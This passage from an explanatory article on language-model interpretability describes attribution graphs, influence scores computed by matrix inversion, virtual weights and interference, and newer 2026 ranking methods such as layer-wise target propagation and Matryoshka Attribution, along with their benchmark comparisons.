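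One of their graphs shows how the 18-layer model completes a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads through features for the word to features that promote its first letter. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one of these words, the features for its first letter became weaker, as they would expect from the graph. "National" had almost no influence, and they suspect this is because it acts mainly on attention patterns.

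A graph with fixed attention cannot show such an effect, and CP-LRP has the same limitation. In another example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes the later one. It leaves out how the model located the earlier "Sally", which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

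### Adding up influence over all paths

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues give each one an influence score, which they calculate in three steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights entering each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. Write the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
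3. Add up the path products over all paths, of any length, from each node to each later node.

Matrix multiplication takes care of the third step. The entry of A² for target t and source s is

(A²)ₜₛ = Σᵤ Aₜᵤ · Aᵤₛ

which has one product for each path of two edges from s to t. In the same way, A³ covers the paths of three edges, and so on. The total influence is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + …

There is no need to compute the powers one by one. Edges only run forward, so the graph has a longest path, of n edges say, and Aⁿ⁺¹ is zero. Multiplying out gives

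(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ) = I − Aⁿ⁺¹ = I

where I is the identity matrix. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A, and taking away I leaves

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example network, the edges of 3 and 4 into the output become 3/7 and 4/7. The edges into h1 become 2/3 from x1 and 1/3 from x2, and those into h2 become 1/2 each. The influence of the inputs on the output is then

- x1: 3/7 · 2/3 + 4/7 · 1/2 = 4/7
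- x2: 3/7 · 1/3 + 4/7 · 1/2 = 3/7

Multiplying the influence scores by the output, 7, gives 4 and 3, the same scores as the LRP rule that divides relevance by absolute size at each layer. The influence score is thus a form of LRP, and it shares that rule's main weakness, which is that it hides whether an input raises or lowers the output. Under the basic rule, x2 has a relevance of −1 because it lowers the output, but its influence of 3/7 is almost as large as x1's 4/7. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. It gives 5/7 and 2/7, which matches the positive-only rule.

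Ignoring signs makes sense when choosing what to keep, since a feature that strongly suppresses the answer also belongs in the explanation. The signs are still visible on the individual edges. Pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. With the default settings, the remaining nodes account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

Repeated averaging also made positive-only heatmaps for different classes look alike. It may affect attribution graphs less because their paths are short. The average path was 2.3 edges long in one example graph, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

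### Checking influence against ablation

Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities shifted. A feature's influence score predicted the size of the shift better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation did.

They also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the change in the second feature's activation when they ablated the first. Few pairs had a large influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

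This correlation is good evidence that the scores are useful for choosing what to study, but several features of the test make it easier than it may appear:

- The comparison uses absolute values, so it cannot detect a wrong sign.
- The perturbation experiments keep attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so they leave out any effect that works by changing where the model attends.
- With attention fixed, a direct effect of one feature on another almost has to agree with the graph, because both follow from the same weights. Only the knock-on effects through other features are a real test.

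In a stricter test, the researchers disturbed the whole corrected copy and the original model in the same way, then compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably more over the following layers. A graph is therefore a more reliable guide to a feature's effects a few layers later than to its effects much later in the model. In many of their case studies, the researchers also had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed meaningfully, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

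### Virtual weights and interference

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but part of each edge is the same on every prompt. When a feature writes to the residual stream and a later feature reads from it directly, the strength of their connection, called a virtual weight, depends only on the model and the transcoder. The virtual weight is the inner product of a vector describing what the first feature adds to the residual stream and a vector describing what the second responds to. Multiplying it by the first feature's activation gives the direct part of the edge.

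Virtual weights are an imperfect map of the whole model because many of them connect features that are never active together. These connections arise because the model has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. For example, three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. If they are spaced evenly, each pair has an inner product of −0.5, so a feature that writes along one direction also affects the features that read from the other two. Researchers call such unwanted connections interference. Similarly, in the example network, scores computed from weights alone add the paths through h1 and h3, although no input activates both neurons.

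For a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

V′ᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, and E is the average over the data. If the features are never active together, the result is zero. With this correction, many more of the top connections made sense. But it can also raise the rank of connections whose virtual weights are tiny, and it removes some connections that matter. For example, if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the correction sets the inhibiting connection to zero.

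A large weight between two features may be harmless if the features are never active together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters to find out whether some connections damage a model's predictions. Expanding the transformer into separate connections between tokens, positions, features and logits gives about 331 million virtual weights.

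The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths outweigh it. None of the three main paths ranks "E" first, but the model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

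Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Its *helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. They had the resources to measure helpfulness fully for only some of the weights. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

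The size of a virtual weight was a poor predictor of whether it was effective or helpful, though the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were both. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. Filtering out interference is therefore not enough to make even this tiny model readable, and Turner and colleagues think a better choice of features is more promising than a better filter.

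### Target propagation and learned rankings

Two other methods from 2026 share relevance patching's goal of ranking a model's parts without measuring each one. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and passes it backwards through the network. Multiplying the result at any layer by a component's output gives that component's score. The method needs one forward and one backward pass and no second prompt. It splits the signal within attention heads and gated layers in the same proportions as AttnLRP and adopts AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax, so it is probably best seen as a close relative of LRP.

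Jantsch and colleagues ranked the attention heads and neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on factual statements and on the task with two names. They tracked the probability of the right answer while removing the top-ranked parts, and again while keeping only those parts. The table gives the difference between the two results, where higher is better. A score can exceed 100 because removing parts that suppress the right answer can make it more likely than in the intact model.

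| Ranking | Factual statements | Two names |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Attention heads by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

Target propagation did much better than the other methods on the factual task. On the task with two names, it barely beat attribution patching, and ranking the attention heads by the size of their activations worked better than either. The comparison did not include relevance patching, so it does not show whether target propagation or relevance patching is more accurate.

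A direct comparison with activation patching gives a clearer idea of the method's accuracy. Over all 1,024 attention heads, on 200 examples of the task with two names, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905. On longer texts the method was about 40 times as fast, taking 129 seconds for a set of questions that took activation patching 5,371 seconds.

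Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn the ranking of components through training. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the program picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged, and moves the others towards their values on a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer as well as possible. Because k varies, training produces a single ranking that works for circuits of any size. After one step, the scores would on average equal a version of integrated gradients, and further training corrects them.

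The researchers tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of models and tasks and averages the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes. The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official ranking, against 1.95 for the next best entry. In the researchers' own tests, it also beat AttnLRP, integrated gradients and direct patching of single components.

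The size of the lead is hard to interpret, because a circuit can score well above 1 if it leaves out components that oppose the answer, and the benchmark gives most of its weight to large circuits. On a second measure, which rewards small circuits that still give the right answer, the trained ranking was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. Training also optimises nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. This helps to find a set of components that preserves a behaviour, but unlike relevance, the trained scores do not divide the output among the components.

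The methods mostly agreed on how to rank attention heads but disagreed on MLP blocks. For MLP blocks, AttnLRP and direct patching stayed close to the trained ranking, while the weaker gradient methods departed from it. Attribution patching had also failed most badly on MLP outputs, and relevance patching brought its largest gains there.
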